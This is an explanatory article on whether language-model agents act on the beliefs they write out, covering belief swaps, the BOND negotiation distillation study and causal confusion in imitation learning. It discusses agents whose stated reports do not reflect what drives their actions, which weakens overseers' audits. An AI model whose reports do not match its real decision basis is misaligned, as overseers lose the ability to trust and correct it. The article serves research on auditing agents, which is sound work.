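# Belief reports and belief-driven action in language-model agents

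## What is the difference between reporting a belief and acting on it?

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Repeating that step produces a whole reply. A language-model agent is a language model connected to something it can act on, such as a web browser, a game or a shop's refund system. Software describes the situation to the model, and the model's reply names an action. The software then performs the action and adds the result to the text the model reads on the next turn. DFKI noted in *2026 International AI Safety Report published* that unreliability is a bigger problem in agents because people have less control over what they do.

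Many agents write down what they take to be true before they act. A customer-service agent may write that the customer probably wants a refund, and a game-playing agent may write that the left-hand door has a 70% chance of being locked. A belief report is a belief that the model writes out, either as a sentence or as a probability distribution. "Belief" here means only a probability about some fact, such as what an opponent wants or where a door is, and does not include values or moral opinions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it is difficult even to define what it would mean for a language model to hold a belief, but experimenters can measure a good deal without a settled definition.

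A language model produces both its report of a belief and the action that follows by predicting text. The report may be the reason for the action, as readers naturally assume, but nothing in that process guarantees that the report contributed to the action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, steer through a small maze drawn in text. In three cases that they single out, the model walked into a wall, although when asked separately about the same position, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

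### A decision with a switching point

Decision theory supplies the standard account of how a belief ought to lead to an action. For example, an agent packing a bag for someone's walk must decide whether to include an umbrella. Whether it will rain is a hidden state, meaning a fact that the agent cannot observe but needs in order to act well. (Machine-learning papers also use "hidden state" for the numbers inside a network, which are less confusingly called "hidden activations".) Experiments usually involve more complex hidden states. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) used the weights that a film-goer puts on eight attributes of a film, and the logic gates inside a sealed circuit.

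Utilities are numbers for how good each outcome is. In the version of the umbrella problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker with an umbrella gets 5 whatever the weather, being dry but encumbered. A walker without one gets 0 in the rain and 10 if the day stays dry. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probability of each state. Writing *p* for the probability of rain:

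EU(take) = 5

EU(leave) = *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 10 = 10(1 − *p*)

Taking the umbrella and leaving it have equal expected value at *p* = 0.5. Taking it is better above that probability, and leaving it is better below. At *p* = 0.6, leaving it has an expected value of only 4, so taking it is better.

To see where a figure like 0.6 might come from, suppose it rains on 40% of days, and dark morning clouds precede 90% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones. Without information about the morning sky, *p* is 0.4 and leaving the umbrella is worth 6. Then a message arrives that the morning is cloudy. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's prior probability by the probability of the evidence in that state, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for rain and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for a dry day. Dividing by their total gives 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6 for rain. This is the posterior probability of rain, its probability given the evidence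 so far. A clear morning would have given 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.1, and leaving the umbrella would have been worth 9.

A planner is an explicit procedure that computes the best action from a belief and a utility function. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) restates the standard result that, in problems with a hidden state and known rules, the posterior is a sufficient summary of the history for choosing actions. A decision-maker that sees only the posterior can therefore do as well as one that sees every message. Some designs use this result to build a belief bottleneck, where the part that chooses the action sees a written belief instead of the full history.

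Inference from action to belief is much weaker. Any probability above 0.5 leads to the same packed umbrella, so someone who sees the umbrella learns at most that the belief was above 0.5. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* that the same holds for Bayesian choice in general. Many beliefs map to one choice, so a model can match an ideal reasoner's choices without matching its beliefs. Some changes of belief should therefore make no difference to the action. A change of belief has decision relevance if it would change the best action. In this example, a move from 0.6 to 0.1 has decision relevance, but a move from 0.6 to 0.9 does not.

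### Three routes from history to action

Several packing agents could behave alike and work quite differently inside.

One possibility is a causal chain in which the history produces the written belief and the written belief produces the action. For example, the agent reads about the clouds, writes 0.6, and then makes a choice that depends on the written 0.6.

Another possibility is that something in the model's activations represents a 60% chance of rain, and this internal belief produces both the report and the action. The written number then accurately reports the belief behind the action but does not affect the action.

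The agent might also produce its report and its action separately. In that case, training has given it one habit of writing 0.6 as the probability of rain after news of clouds, and another of packing the umbrella after the same news, without using any probability of rain to decide whether to pack.

On ordinary mornings, these agents all write 0.6 and pack the umbrella after clouds, and write 0.1 and leave it after a clear sky, so their behavior doesn't distinguish them. Checking the action against the belief doesn't help either. Okcu and colleagues define a "belief-action gap" as the expected utility that an action gives up compared with the best action under the agent's estimated belief, and on these mornings the gap would be zero for every agent. A difference might appear if a second message reports that the clouds have blown over, and the agent with separate routes lowers its number but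 packs the umbrella anyway. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this point about written reasoning. When the reasoning and the answer have no causal connection, the responses alone hardly reveal it until the two visibly disagree.

Instead of waiting for an odd morning, an experimenter can do a belief swap, which means replacing the agent's belief with another and checking whether the action changes. For example, on a cloudy morning the experimenter replaces the 0.6 that the agent has just written with 0.1 and lets the agent continue. A more invasive version changes the internal quantity behind the report before the agent has written anything.

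| How the agent works | Written 0.6 becomes 0.1 | Internal 0.6 becomes 0.1 before writing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Leaves the umbrella | Writes 0.1, leaves the umbrella |
| Shared internal belief | Packs the umbrella | Writes 0.1, leaves the umbrella |
| Separate routes | Packs the umbrella | Writes 0.1, packs the umbrella |

Swapping the text of a written belief can show whether it causes the action, but can't distinguish between the other two possibilities. If the action doesn't change after the swap, it may still depend on a belief inside the model that the edit didn't reach. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that the written belief didn't affect the action, but not that the agent acted without a belief.

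An encoded belief is information about the state of the world that researchers can read from the model's hidden activations, whether or not the model uses it. They usually do this with a probe, a small predictor trained to recover the state from the activations. Okcu and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information is available, not that it governs behaviour. In the agent with separate routes, a probe could well find the 0.6, because the agent needs that information to produce its report.

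The pure cases are also idealisations, because every earlier token, whether in the history or the written belief, can influence the action a language model produces. Bao and colleagues therefore classify a model's behaviour on a given task by experiment. They hold the instruction fixed and corrupt the written reasoning, for instance by replacing its numbers with random digits, and then hold the reasoning fixed and alter the instruction. They call the structure a causal chain if only the reasoning affects the answer, a common cause if only the instruction does, full connection if both do, and isolation if neither does. The common-cause category includes both the shared internal belief and the separate routes, because their edits change only text and so can't distinguish the two.

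One model can fall into different categories on different tasks. In *Correlation or Causation*, a follow-up with more recent models, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) corrupted the working that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had written for arithmetic problems. Its accuracy fell from 0.816 to 0.040 on three-digit multiplication, but only from 0.998 to 0.994 on nine-digit addition, where the written working hardly mattered. A hint at a wrong answer in the instruction cut addition accuracy to 0.826. Fu and colleagues think a language model's real behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning from the text and explaining an answer it reached some other way. The statistical test only shows which of these dominates.

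### How much change a swap should cause

Because mixtures are likely, the link between belief and action is best treated as a matter of degree. Belief-to-action coupling is the degree to which changing the agent's belief, with all else fixed, changes its action as the new belief requires. An experiment that changes only the written belief is evidence about how strongly the action is coupled to the report, but it does not settle how strongly the action is coupled to an encoded belief.

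The phrase "as the new belief requires" matters because some new beliefs require no change in action. If an agent is carrying an umbrella and its probability of rain is changed from 0.6 to 0.9, it should keep the umbrella, and dropping it would be the wrong response. A count of changed actions therefore means little until it is compared with the required change rate, which is the share of belief swaps after which a reference planner, given the new belief, would change its action.

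Suppose an experimenter swaps the packing agent's written belief 200 times and the agent changes its action after 4 of the swaps, or 2%. If most of the new beliefs fell on the other side of 0.5 and the planner would have changed its action 100 times, the agent's written beliefs barely affect its actions. If nearly all of the new beliefs stayed above 0.5 and the planner would have changed its action only 5 times, the same 2% could mean that the agent's actions follow its written beliefs almost perfectly, provided its 4 changes came after swaps that would also have changed the planner's action.

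### Learning to report from a teacher

Agents that write numerical beliefs often learn to do so by imitation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to predict, token by token, the outputs in a set of examples. In distillation, another system, called the teacher, produces those outputs, and the model that learns to reproduce them is called the student.

Li and colleagues trained a language model to imitate a teacher, a small Bayesian program with no neural network. The teacher keeps a probability distribution over the hidden state, updates it after each answer, and asks the question it expects to be most informative. They ran the teacher on thousands of synthetic episodes and turned each run into a chat transcript. One set of transcripts contained only the teacher's actions, while another put a compact written version of the teacher's belief before each action. They then fine-tuned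 the student, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the transcripts. The teacher computes each question from its belief, but even in the second set, the student sees only text in which a belief is followed by an action.

Experimenters can check the quality of a student's stated beliefs with the Brier score, which goes back to a paper on weather forecasting, Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For a yes-or-no event, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). An agent that writes 0.6 for rain scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it rains and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always writes 0.5 scores 0.25.

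With more than two possibilities, one convention takes the squared difference for each possibility and averages them. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, use it for six possible rankings of what an opponent wants. Spreading the probability evenly, with 1/6 on each ranking, gives

[(1 − 1/6)² + 5 × (1/6)²] / 6 = 5/36 ≈ 0.139

A belief with probability 0.5 on the true ranking and 0.1 on each of the other five has a score of (0.25 + 5 × 0.01) / 6 = 0.05. Another convention sums the squared errors without dividing by six, so scores can be compared only if they use the same convention.

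### Accurate beliefs and faithful action

The Brier score and calibration both measure how well the stated beliefs fit the world, and neither takes the action into account. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that it rains on about 60% of the mornings on which the agent writes 0.6. An agent with a poor sense of the weather may write 0.1 when the evidence supports 0.6 and, because of that 0.1, send its owner out without an umbrella. Its coupling is perfect even though its belief is wrong, because it acted on the belief it stated. Yamin and colleagues note that a decision-maker can hold inaccurate beliefs "in good faith", and that a language model can also state probabilities that don't reflect what governs its decisions. They suggest fine-tuning as one possible cause of this mismatch. Cui and Lin found the opposite combination, good beliefs with weak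 coupling, in a student model that kept much of its teacher's accuracy about opponents but changed its action on fewer than 2% of turns when they replaced its stated belief.

The difference matters most to people who use belief reports to diagnose an agent's failures. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that asks patients too few follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating each question as a burden on the patient, and the remedies differ. If the agent reported 60% confidence in its diagnosis and such reports were well calibrated, a developer would rule out overconfidence and change how the agent weighs the burden of asking. But if the reports have no connection with the decision to stop asking, the developer has no basis for ruling out overconfidence as the cause.

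When the same internal belief drives both an agent's report and its action, an auditor can rely on the report as good evidence of why the agent acted. But if an overseer replaces a false number in the report with the correct one, the action will not change, because the agent did not use the written number to choose it. The overseer would have to provide new evidence that shifts the internal belief, or alter the model. Editing a report corrects the agent's action only to the extent that the action depends on the written text.

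## What happened when a Bayesian negotiator was distilled into a language model?

In May 2026, Cui and Lin published BOND, short for Bayesian Opponent-belief Negotiation Distillation. Its teacher keeps a posterior over what the other negotiator wants and passes it to a planner that picks the action. Its student is a language model trained to write out both the posterior and the action. Cui and Lin wanted a negotiator whose beliefs about its opponent people could read and score on every turn. The system is also a good test of whether imitation carries over the link between belief and action. The teacher certainly has this link, because its planner takes the posterior as a direct input, so a different posterior can produce a different offer.

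### The campsite task

*CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) paired online workers as campsite neighbours who had to divide nine extra packages, three each of food, water and firewood. Each participant received a random ranking of the three items. A package of the top item earned 5 points, the middle item 4 and the lowest 3, so taking everything was worth 36. The neighbours chatted in English until they agreed on a split. One then entered it formally, and the other could accept it, reject it or walk away. The dataset has 1,030 dialogues.

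Participants knew their own ranking and had to work out their neighbour's. Three items can be ranked in only six ways, so a program can keep a separate probability for each ranking. *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation* (2022) had already defined the task as predicting the opponent's priority order from the dialogue so far.

What negotiators say can be misleading evidence of their priorities. In one of Chawla and colleagues' sample dialogues, a camper ranks water first, then food, then firewood. The neighbour ranks food first, then firewood, then water, but opens by asking for firewood because their group likes big fires. The neighbour doesn't offer to give up all the water in return for all the food until later. The camper gets three packages of water and one of food, worth 19 points, and the neighbour gets three of firewood and two of food, worth 22.

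### How the teacher chooses

The teacher uses a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Li and colleagues used as a student, to score how well the dialogue fits each of the six rankings. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(ranking | dialogue) ∝ P(ranking) × P(dialogue | ranking)

The model's score stands in for the last factor.

The teacher is less Bayesian than it looks. It rereads the whole dialogue for each update, so the language model does most of the weighing of old evidence against new. A textbook Bayesian would instead score each new message by itself and multiply the result into the running posterior. Cui and Lin tried that, and it failed at every setting. The best version had a Brier score of 0.176, worse than the 0.139 of a uniform distribution, and its most probable ranking was right on 12.8% of turns, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

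The planner takes the posterior and scores a menu of possible splits:

score(split) = own points + λ × expected points for the opponent

The expected points are an average over the six rankings, weighted by the posterior. The weight λ sets how much a point for the opponent counts relative to one's own. Cui and Lin set it to 1 in their main runs, so the planner maximises the expected joint total.

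Suppose the camper's planner assigns a probability of 0.7 to the neighbour's true ranking (food, firewood, water) and 0.3 to the ranking firewood, food, water. A package of food is then worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7 points to the neighbour and 4 to the camper, so the planner gives away all the food. It also gives away the firewood and keeps the water. The planner has an acceptance margin of 5, which presumably means that it accepts an offer scoring at most 5 points below its best split.

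### What the student learned to write

The student is another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cui and Lin fine-tuned it on 10,293 examples generated by the teacher, repeating some of the rarer formal decisions so that ordinary conversation would not swamp them. On each turn the student reads its own priorities, the reasons for them and the dialogue so far, along with a marker for negotiating style. It then fills in four tagged fields, always in the same order:

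- a posterior, with one probability for each of the six rankings
- an intent, which is to submit a split, accept, reject, walk away or simply talk
- the content of the action, such as the proposed split
- the message that the opponent will read

Because the posterior comes first, the format leaves room for a causal chain from written belief to action, but it doesn't require one.

### Accurate beliefs and ordinary decisions

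Cui and Lin held back 150 dialogues for testing and followed one of the two participants in each, which gave 1,054 turns. At every turn, each system read the human dialogue so far and produced its own response. No system negotiated a deal from start to finish, so the decision scores measure agreement with what the human did next and don't directly measure points won.

| System | Brier score (lower is better) | Agreement on accepting (F1) | Similarity of bids (cosine) |
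|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian teacher | 0.085 | 0.897 | 0.744 |
| Student | 0.114 | 0.908 | 0.915 |
| Student trained without the posterior | none | 0.921 | 0.926 |
| Prompted 70B model | 0.194 | 0.947 | 0.815 |
| Planner given equal probabilities | 0.139 | 0.926 | 0.733 |

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a system accepts an offer the human refused or fails to accept one the human accepted. The cosine compares the packages in a system's bid with those in the human's and reaches 1 when the proportions are the same. For some systems, the cosine is based on few bids: 86 for the teacher, 29 for the 70B model and 14 for the student.

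The student's beliefs were more accurate than an even spread over the rankings. Its Brier score was 0.114, compared with 0.139 for the even spread and 0.085 for the teacher (lower is better), so it kept a little under half of the teacher's advantage. In a rerun, the student's most probable ranking was right on 52% of turns. On the opening turn, when it had almost no evidence, its Brier score was slightly worse than the even spread's.

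Learning from the teacher's probabilities seems to have helped. Cui and Lin also trained a model directly on the true rankings. Its top choice was right on 45% of turns, far above chance, but its Brier score was 0.163 because it was overconfident when wrong. Keyword rules scored 0.134, only slightly better than an even spread, and their top choice was right on 19% of turns. The teacher scored 0.085, so the language model picked up a lot that the rules missed.

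The student trained without the posterior field did slightly better on both decision measures, but the difference is too small to mean much. The systems had fewer than a hundred offers to accept or refuse, so a gap of 0.013 in F1 comes to about two decisions. The result does show that a student can learn to decide this well without writing down a belief about its opponent. Cui and Lin accordingly credit the posterior with making the student easier to inspect, not with improving its choices.

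The mismatch between reported beliefs and actions was sharper in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Cui and Lin prompted, without fine-tuning, to work through observation, inference about the opponent, planning and response. It matched human decisions about whether to accept offers better than any other system did, and its bids were closer to human bids than the teacher's were. Yet the beliefs it reported were worse than assigning equal probability to every possibility.

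Part of that bad score could come from how it was measured. The model does not write probabilities unprompted, so five answers were sampled and each ranking's share of the votes was used as its probability. Five votes give a noisy estimate, but the noise can add at most 1/36, or about 0.028, to the expected Brier score. Subtracting that leaves about 0.166, still worse than 0.139. More seriously, vote shares may not match the model's probabilities. A model that is 40% sure of one ranking and less sure of every other may name that ranking all five times, giving it a vote share of 100%. The mismatch holds for these offers and these elicited answers, but it is weaker evidence that the model had a poor idea of its opponent.

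*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap in larger prompted negotiators. When told the other side's priorities, they modelled them accurately but gained no reliable advantage.

### Replacing the posterior

To test whether the student used the beliefs it wrote, Cui and Lin ran a belief swap on all 1,054 turns. They first let the student respond normally and recorded its intent and the content of its action. Then they returned to the same point in the dialogue, filled in the posterior field with all of the probability on the opponent's true ranking, and let the student write the remaining fields. In an adversarial version, they put all of the probability on the ranking farthest from the true one, which for three items is the reverse order. If the neighbour wanted food, firewood and water in that order, the student would be given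 the belief that he wanted water, firewood and food. They counted an action as changed if the intent or the content differed from the normal run, but not if only the wording of the message differed.

The correct belief changed the student's action on 16 turns (1.5%), and the adversarial belief changed it on 19 (1.8%). Of the 16 changes under the correct belief, 5 brought the student into agreement with the human and 11 took it out of agreement. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, so there is little reason to think the correct belief made the student worse, and there is no sign that it helped.

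Cui and Lin conclude that fine-tuning passed on the posterior and the action more strongly than the dependence between them. They do not consider correcting the posterior a reliable way to control the student, and they describe its beliefs and actions as products of parallel pathways.

However, agreement with the human is an imperfect measure of coupling. Coupling depends on whether the action changes as the new belief requires, and the human may not have acted as the planner would. Even the teacher's bids, computed from the best posteriors in the experiment, had a similarity of only 0.744 to the human bids. Some of the 11 changes away from the human's action could therefore have been changes towards the planner's choice. Comparing the student's new action with the planner's action under the new belief would settle this.

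### Comparing the student's actions with its own beliefs

Without changing anything, Cui and Lin also compared the student's actions in 181 turns with a formal decision to what the planner would have recommended from the student's own posterior. They separately noted whether the student's most probable ranking was the true one.

| Student's most probable ranking | Action matched the planner | Action did not match |
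|---|---|---|
| Right | 27% of turns | 37% of turns |
| Wrong | 15% of turns | 21% of turns |

On 67 turns, the student had the right ranking but acted against the planner, and on 27 it had the wrong ranking but acted as the planner would. Cui and Lin present this as the benefit of a readable belief, since a developer can trace some failures to a wrong belief about the opponent and others to what happened after the belief was formed.

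In the table, the student's action matched the planner 42% of the time, both when its ranking was right (27 / (27 + 37)) and when it was wrong (15 / (15 + 21)). Even a perfectly coupled student would be expected to have equal rates, because Cui and Lin judged each action against the belief the student had actually written, true or false. But a student that used its posterior as the teacher does would match at a rate near 100% in both rows, far above 42%.

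Individual cases show the same thing. In one dialogue, the student correctly gave the opponent's ranking as water, firewood, food, then rejected a deal that both the human and the planner accepted. In another, the student swapped water and firewood in the ranking. Given that mistaken belief, the planner would have rejected the offer and made another. But the student accepted it, as the human had, so checking only its action would have revealed no problem.

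Some of the mismatch may arise because the student rarely made formal bids. It produced a readable one on about a sixth of the turns where the human submitted a split, and on most of the others it kept talking. Cui and Lin checked five of the turns where it kept talking and judged four sensible. If the comparison counted talking as a mismatch whenever the planner would have bid, then part of the 58% mismatch reflects how rarely the student bid, which is a different fault from ignoring a belief. The student and the planner could also have picked different splits with the same score.

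### How many actions should have changed?

The figure of under 2% is low partly because most of the 1,054 turns are conversation, where the student's intent is to talk both before and after the swap. Only 181 turns called for a formal decision. The correct belief therefore changed at most 16 / 181 = 9% of formal decisions, and the adversarial belief at most 19 / 181 = 10%. The actual rates may be lower, since some of the changes may have fallen on other turns.

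About 10% is still low if the planner would have changed its action on most of those turns. Cui and Lin did not report how often it would have, but the planner's formula gives some idea.

With λ at 1, the planner can make a best choice for its top and lowest items without any information about the opponent. Each package adds its value to whoever gets it, so the planner should keep a package if it is worth more to its own side than its expected value to the opponent, and give it away if it is worth less. A package of the planner's top item is worth 5 to its side and at most 5 to the opponent under any belief, so keeping all three is always among the best choices. A package of its lowest item is worth 3 to its side and at least 3 to the opponent, so giving all three away is also always among the best choices.

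Only the middle item is left. It is worth 4 to its owner, and its expected value to the opponent is

4 + P(it is the opponent's top item) − P(it is the opponent's lowest item)

The planner should give its middle-ranked item away if the opponent is more likely to rank it top than lowest, and keep it if lowest is more likely. When the two are equally likely, any division is as good as any other. For example, a camper who ranks water, food and firewood in that order, and is certain of the neighbour's ranking, should give the food away if the neighbour ranks it top and keep it if the neighbour ranks it lowest. If the neighbour also ranks food second, the camper can divide it in any way.

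| Neighbour's ranking | What to do with the food | Best joint total |
|---|---|---|
| Water, food, firewood | Makes no difference | 36 |
| Water, firewood, food | Keep it | 39 |
| Food, water, firewood | Give it away | 39 |
| Food, firewood, water | Give it away | 42 |
| Firewood, water, food | Keep it | 42 |
| Firewood, food, water | Makes no difference | 42 |

The totals agree with the maximum joint scores of 36, 39 and 42 that Chawla and colleagues give. The best total averages 40 over the six rankings. A camper who always kept the water and food and gave away the firewood, whatever the neighbour said, would lose 3 points in two of the six rows and nothing in the others, for an average of 39. By the planner's own measure, perfect knowledge of the opponent therefore raises the average total by only one point.

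Runs of the teacher with λ set to 1 are consistent with this. For participants whom a survey had classed as self-interested, its splits averaged joint totals of 38.4 out of a possible 39 and 41.8 out of a possible 42. A planner that knew nothing about the opponent would average 37.5 and 41 if all the rankings were equally common. The teacher's posterior therefore improved its offers by less than a point.

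Cui and Lin's own ablation supports the same conclusion. They removed the information from the posterior by giving the planner equal probabilities on every turn. Its bids had a similarity of 0.733 to the human bids, against 0.744 for the real teacher, and it agreed with the humans on accepting more often than the teacher did (0.926 against 0.897). The planner scarcely needed the posterior to score well on these measures, so a student could learn to imitate good decisions without it too.

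Accepting depends on the belief even less than bidding does. With equal probabilities, every package given away counts for 4 points, and the score of an offer reduces to

36 + (packages of one's top item) − (packages of one's lowest item)

This runs from 33 to 39. If the margin of 5 works as it appears to, the planner would refuse only an offer that gave it none of its top item and all three packages of its lowest. It would therefore accept almost any offer a reasonable neighbour might make. Accepting nearly everything would usually match what the humans in this dataset did, since a participant walked away in only 36 of the 1,030 dialogues. In the test, the human had an offer to answer on 87 turns. If the humans accepted 75 of those offers, a program that accepted everything would have an F1 of 0.926. The number 75 is a guess, but a likely one, because nearly all of the 150 dialogues ended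 in a deal and each participant would be the one to accept about half the time.

The deal in the sample dialogue shows that swapping a belief might matter little. With the neighbour's true ranking, the offer of three water and one food has a joint total of 41, against a best possible 42. With the reversed ranking, the total is 37, against a best possible 39. The planner would accept in both cases, even though the reversed ranking is the most wrong belief available.

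When the opponent's ranking is reversed, the correct bid changes in four of the six rows of the table, because the middle item switches between being kept and being given away. An adversarial swap should therefore change about two-thirds of the bids made by a planner that began with a confident and correct belief. But the student attempted a formal bid on only 22 turns in the whole test, and two-thirds of 22 is about 15, or 1.4% of 1,054. If acceptances almost never needed to change, a student whose formal bids followed its written posterior perfectly could have produced an overall change rate close to the one Cui and Lin observed.

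That most favourable reading is probably wrong. It requires almost all of the changes to be bids that switched the middle item as the planner would. If the student had been bidding that way, false beliefs should have changed its bids extensively, and might have made them less similar to the human ones. Instead, their average similarity to the human bids rose from 0.909 in the normal run to 0.942 under the adversarial belief. This is only weak evidence that the bids did not follow the false posterior, because there were so few bids and the two runs had different numbers of them. The student's selected cases also include an acceptance and a rejection that went against the planner on its own belief, and those have nothing to do with the shortage of bids.

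The correct swap is also less informative than the adversarial one because the student's posterior already put the right ranking first on about half of the turns, so the swap only made the student more confident. Going from 60% to 100% on the same ranking will seldom change what the planner does with the middle item, so a change rate near zero was the correct response for much of the test.

### A belief the swap could not reach

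Even if the required change rate turned out to be high, the student might still act on a belief about its opponent, because the swap replaced the written posterior but left the dialogue in place. If the neighbour has just offered all the water for all the food, the student can infer that the neighbour cares most about food, whatever the posterior field now contains. As with the umbrella, an unchanged action could mean either that the report and the action draw on the same internal belief or that they are produced separately. Cui and Lin's phrase "parallel pathways" suggests separate routes, but their experiment can't distinguish the two.

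The evidence from the student trained without a posterior field is also inconclusive. That student may have inferred the opponent's ranking without writing it down, or it may have learned to accept most offers in friendly conversations, which would probably be enough given the arithmetic above.

The results support a narrower finding than the headline figure suggests. The student's written posterior predicted what the opponent wanted better than a uniform distribution would, but much less well than the teacher's did. Overwriting it changed at most about a tenth of the student's formal decisions, and overwriting it with the opponent's true preferences did not bring those decisions closer to the human ones. An operator who corrected the posterior to improve the student's decisions would usually have seen no effect. Given the student's low rate of agreement with the planner, its actions probably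 depended much less on its beliefs than the teacher's did. How much less remains unmeasured, because even the teacher made little use of its beliefs in this game.

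## Why can supervised fine-tuning copy a belief and an action without the link between them?

In supervised fine-tuning, the training loss depends only on how much probability the student gives to each token that the teacher wrote. Li and colleagues use the standard version. They add up −log p over the tokens of the agent's own turns and leave out the instructions and the other party's replies. Let *h* be the history, *b* the belief and *a* the action. The belief comes before the action in the text, so the chain rule of probability splits the loss on one turn into two terms:

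loss = −log p(*b* | *h*) − log p(*a* | *h*, *b*)

The belief term is small if the student assigns high probability to the teacher's belief given the history, and the action term is small if the student assigns high probability to the teacher's action given the history and that belief. In the action term, *b* is always the belief the teacher wrote, even where the student would have written a different one.

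The action term lets the student use the belief to choose an action, but the student can also use the history. The teacher's belief is a function of the history, because Bayes' rule with a fixed prior always gives the same posterior for the same history. Each history therefore appears in the training data only with its matching belief. The loss doesn't depend on what the student would do with a mismatched pair, which is what a belief swap creates.

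### Two students with the same loss

Suppose the umbrella agent is now the teacher. After clouds, it still writes 0.6 and packs the umbrella, and after a clear sky, it writes 0.1 and doesn't pack it. Two students learn from its transcripts and reproduce the written beliefs equally well, but they choose actions differently. One, the history-reader, decides based on the clouds and ignores the written number. The other, the belief-reader, packs if the number is above 0.5 and ignores the clouds. Each student gives a probability of 0.99 to the action its rule picks.

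| Morning | Written belief | In the training data? | History-reader packs | Belief-reader packs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 0.6 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Clear | 0.1 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cloudy | 0.1 | Never | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Clear | 0.6 | Never | 0.01 | 0.99 |

On every training example, both students have the same belief loss and the same action loss of −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145 bits, so their total losses are equal. An experimenter then swaps the two written numbers. Every swap crosses the threshold of 0.5, so each student's most probable action should change every time. The belief-reader's action does change every time, but the history-reader's never changes.

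More transcripts from the same teacher would repeat the rows already in the training data. A held-out test set from that teacher has the same rows, so the students would get the same test loss and the same Brier score. A student that packed the umbrella on half of the mismatched mornings would also have the same loss. In statistical terms, belief-to-action coupling is non-identifiable from this teacher's transcripts, which means that no amount of them can determine it.

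What a student does with a mismatched pair must then depend on something other than the loss, such as habits the model acquired before fine-tuning or whichever rule the optimiser happens to reach first. Models do differ on such pairs. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), models first wrote a correct description of where things were in an image, and the experimenters then replaced the image with one that contradicted the description. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered from the new image, while Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 answered from their own text. The last three ran with reasoning switched off, whereas Claude and GPT reasoned before answering, so the difference may come from the settings as much as from the models.

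Earlier work on distillation raised the same worry. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added a counterfactual training objective to stop student models from ignoring the rationales they had learned to write.

### An older form of the problem

People who train robots and cars by imitation ran into the same difficulty earlier. In behavioural cloning, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) learns to predict what an expert did from what the expert observed, much as SFT does with text. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two networks learn to drive from the same demonstrations. Both see the road, but only one also sees the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network that sees the dashboard can reach a low training loss by predicting braking from the light, but on a real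 road it then brakes only if the light is already on.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) demonstrates the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the observations. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better than the policy that didn't, but earned less reward when it played. The paper also reprints results from a study of driving in a video game, where a policy that knew the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The most common version of the effect is the copycat problem, in which a policy that sees past observations learns to repeat its last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020)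 addresses this problem.

De Haan and colleagues state the problem in the notation of causal inference, where p(*a* | *x*) is the distribution of the expert's action when *x* happens to occur, and p(*a* | do(*x*)) is its distribution when someone sets *x*. In the demonstrations, the brake light is on when the expert brakes, but if a passenger rewired the light to stay on, the expert would drive as before. For a teacher with a planner, p(*a* | *h*, do(*b*)) is whatever the planner recommends for the belief *b*, regardless of the history *h*. The transcripts determine p(*a* | *h*, *b*) only for histories paired with their matching beliefs, so we cannot tell from them what the teacher would have done with another belief. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner must have the right causal graph to answer such "do" questions correctly. They propose intervening, either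 by asking the expert what to do in selected states or by trying out candidate policies and comparing their rewards.

A history-reader is harder to catch than the dashboard-watching driver. The dashboard light is an effect of braking, so a policy that relies on it soon fails. The clouds are a cause of the teacher's packing, and the history-reader only skips the belief in between, so it can act well as long as its written belief fits the history. Problems start if an operator edits the belief or the student writes a wrong one. Cui and Lin's student put the right ranking first on only about half of its turns, so it must often have chosen an action after a belief that its teacher would not have written. Ignoring the belief may even have protected some of those actions from the error, but it would also have made the belief useless for explaining them.

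Researchers disagree about whether a larger and more varied set of demonstrations would solve the problem. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, cite an earlier paper that rejects the causal diagnosis and blames covariate shift, in which a policy's own actions lead it into situations its training data did not cover. On that account, wider coverage should help. Guo and colleagues, however, call this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning", with current examples such as robot models that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

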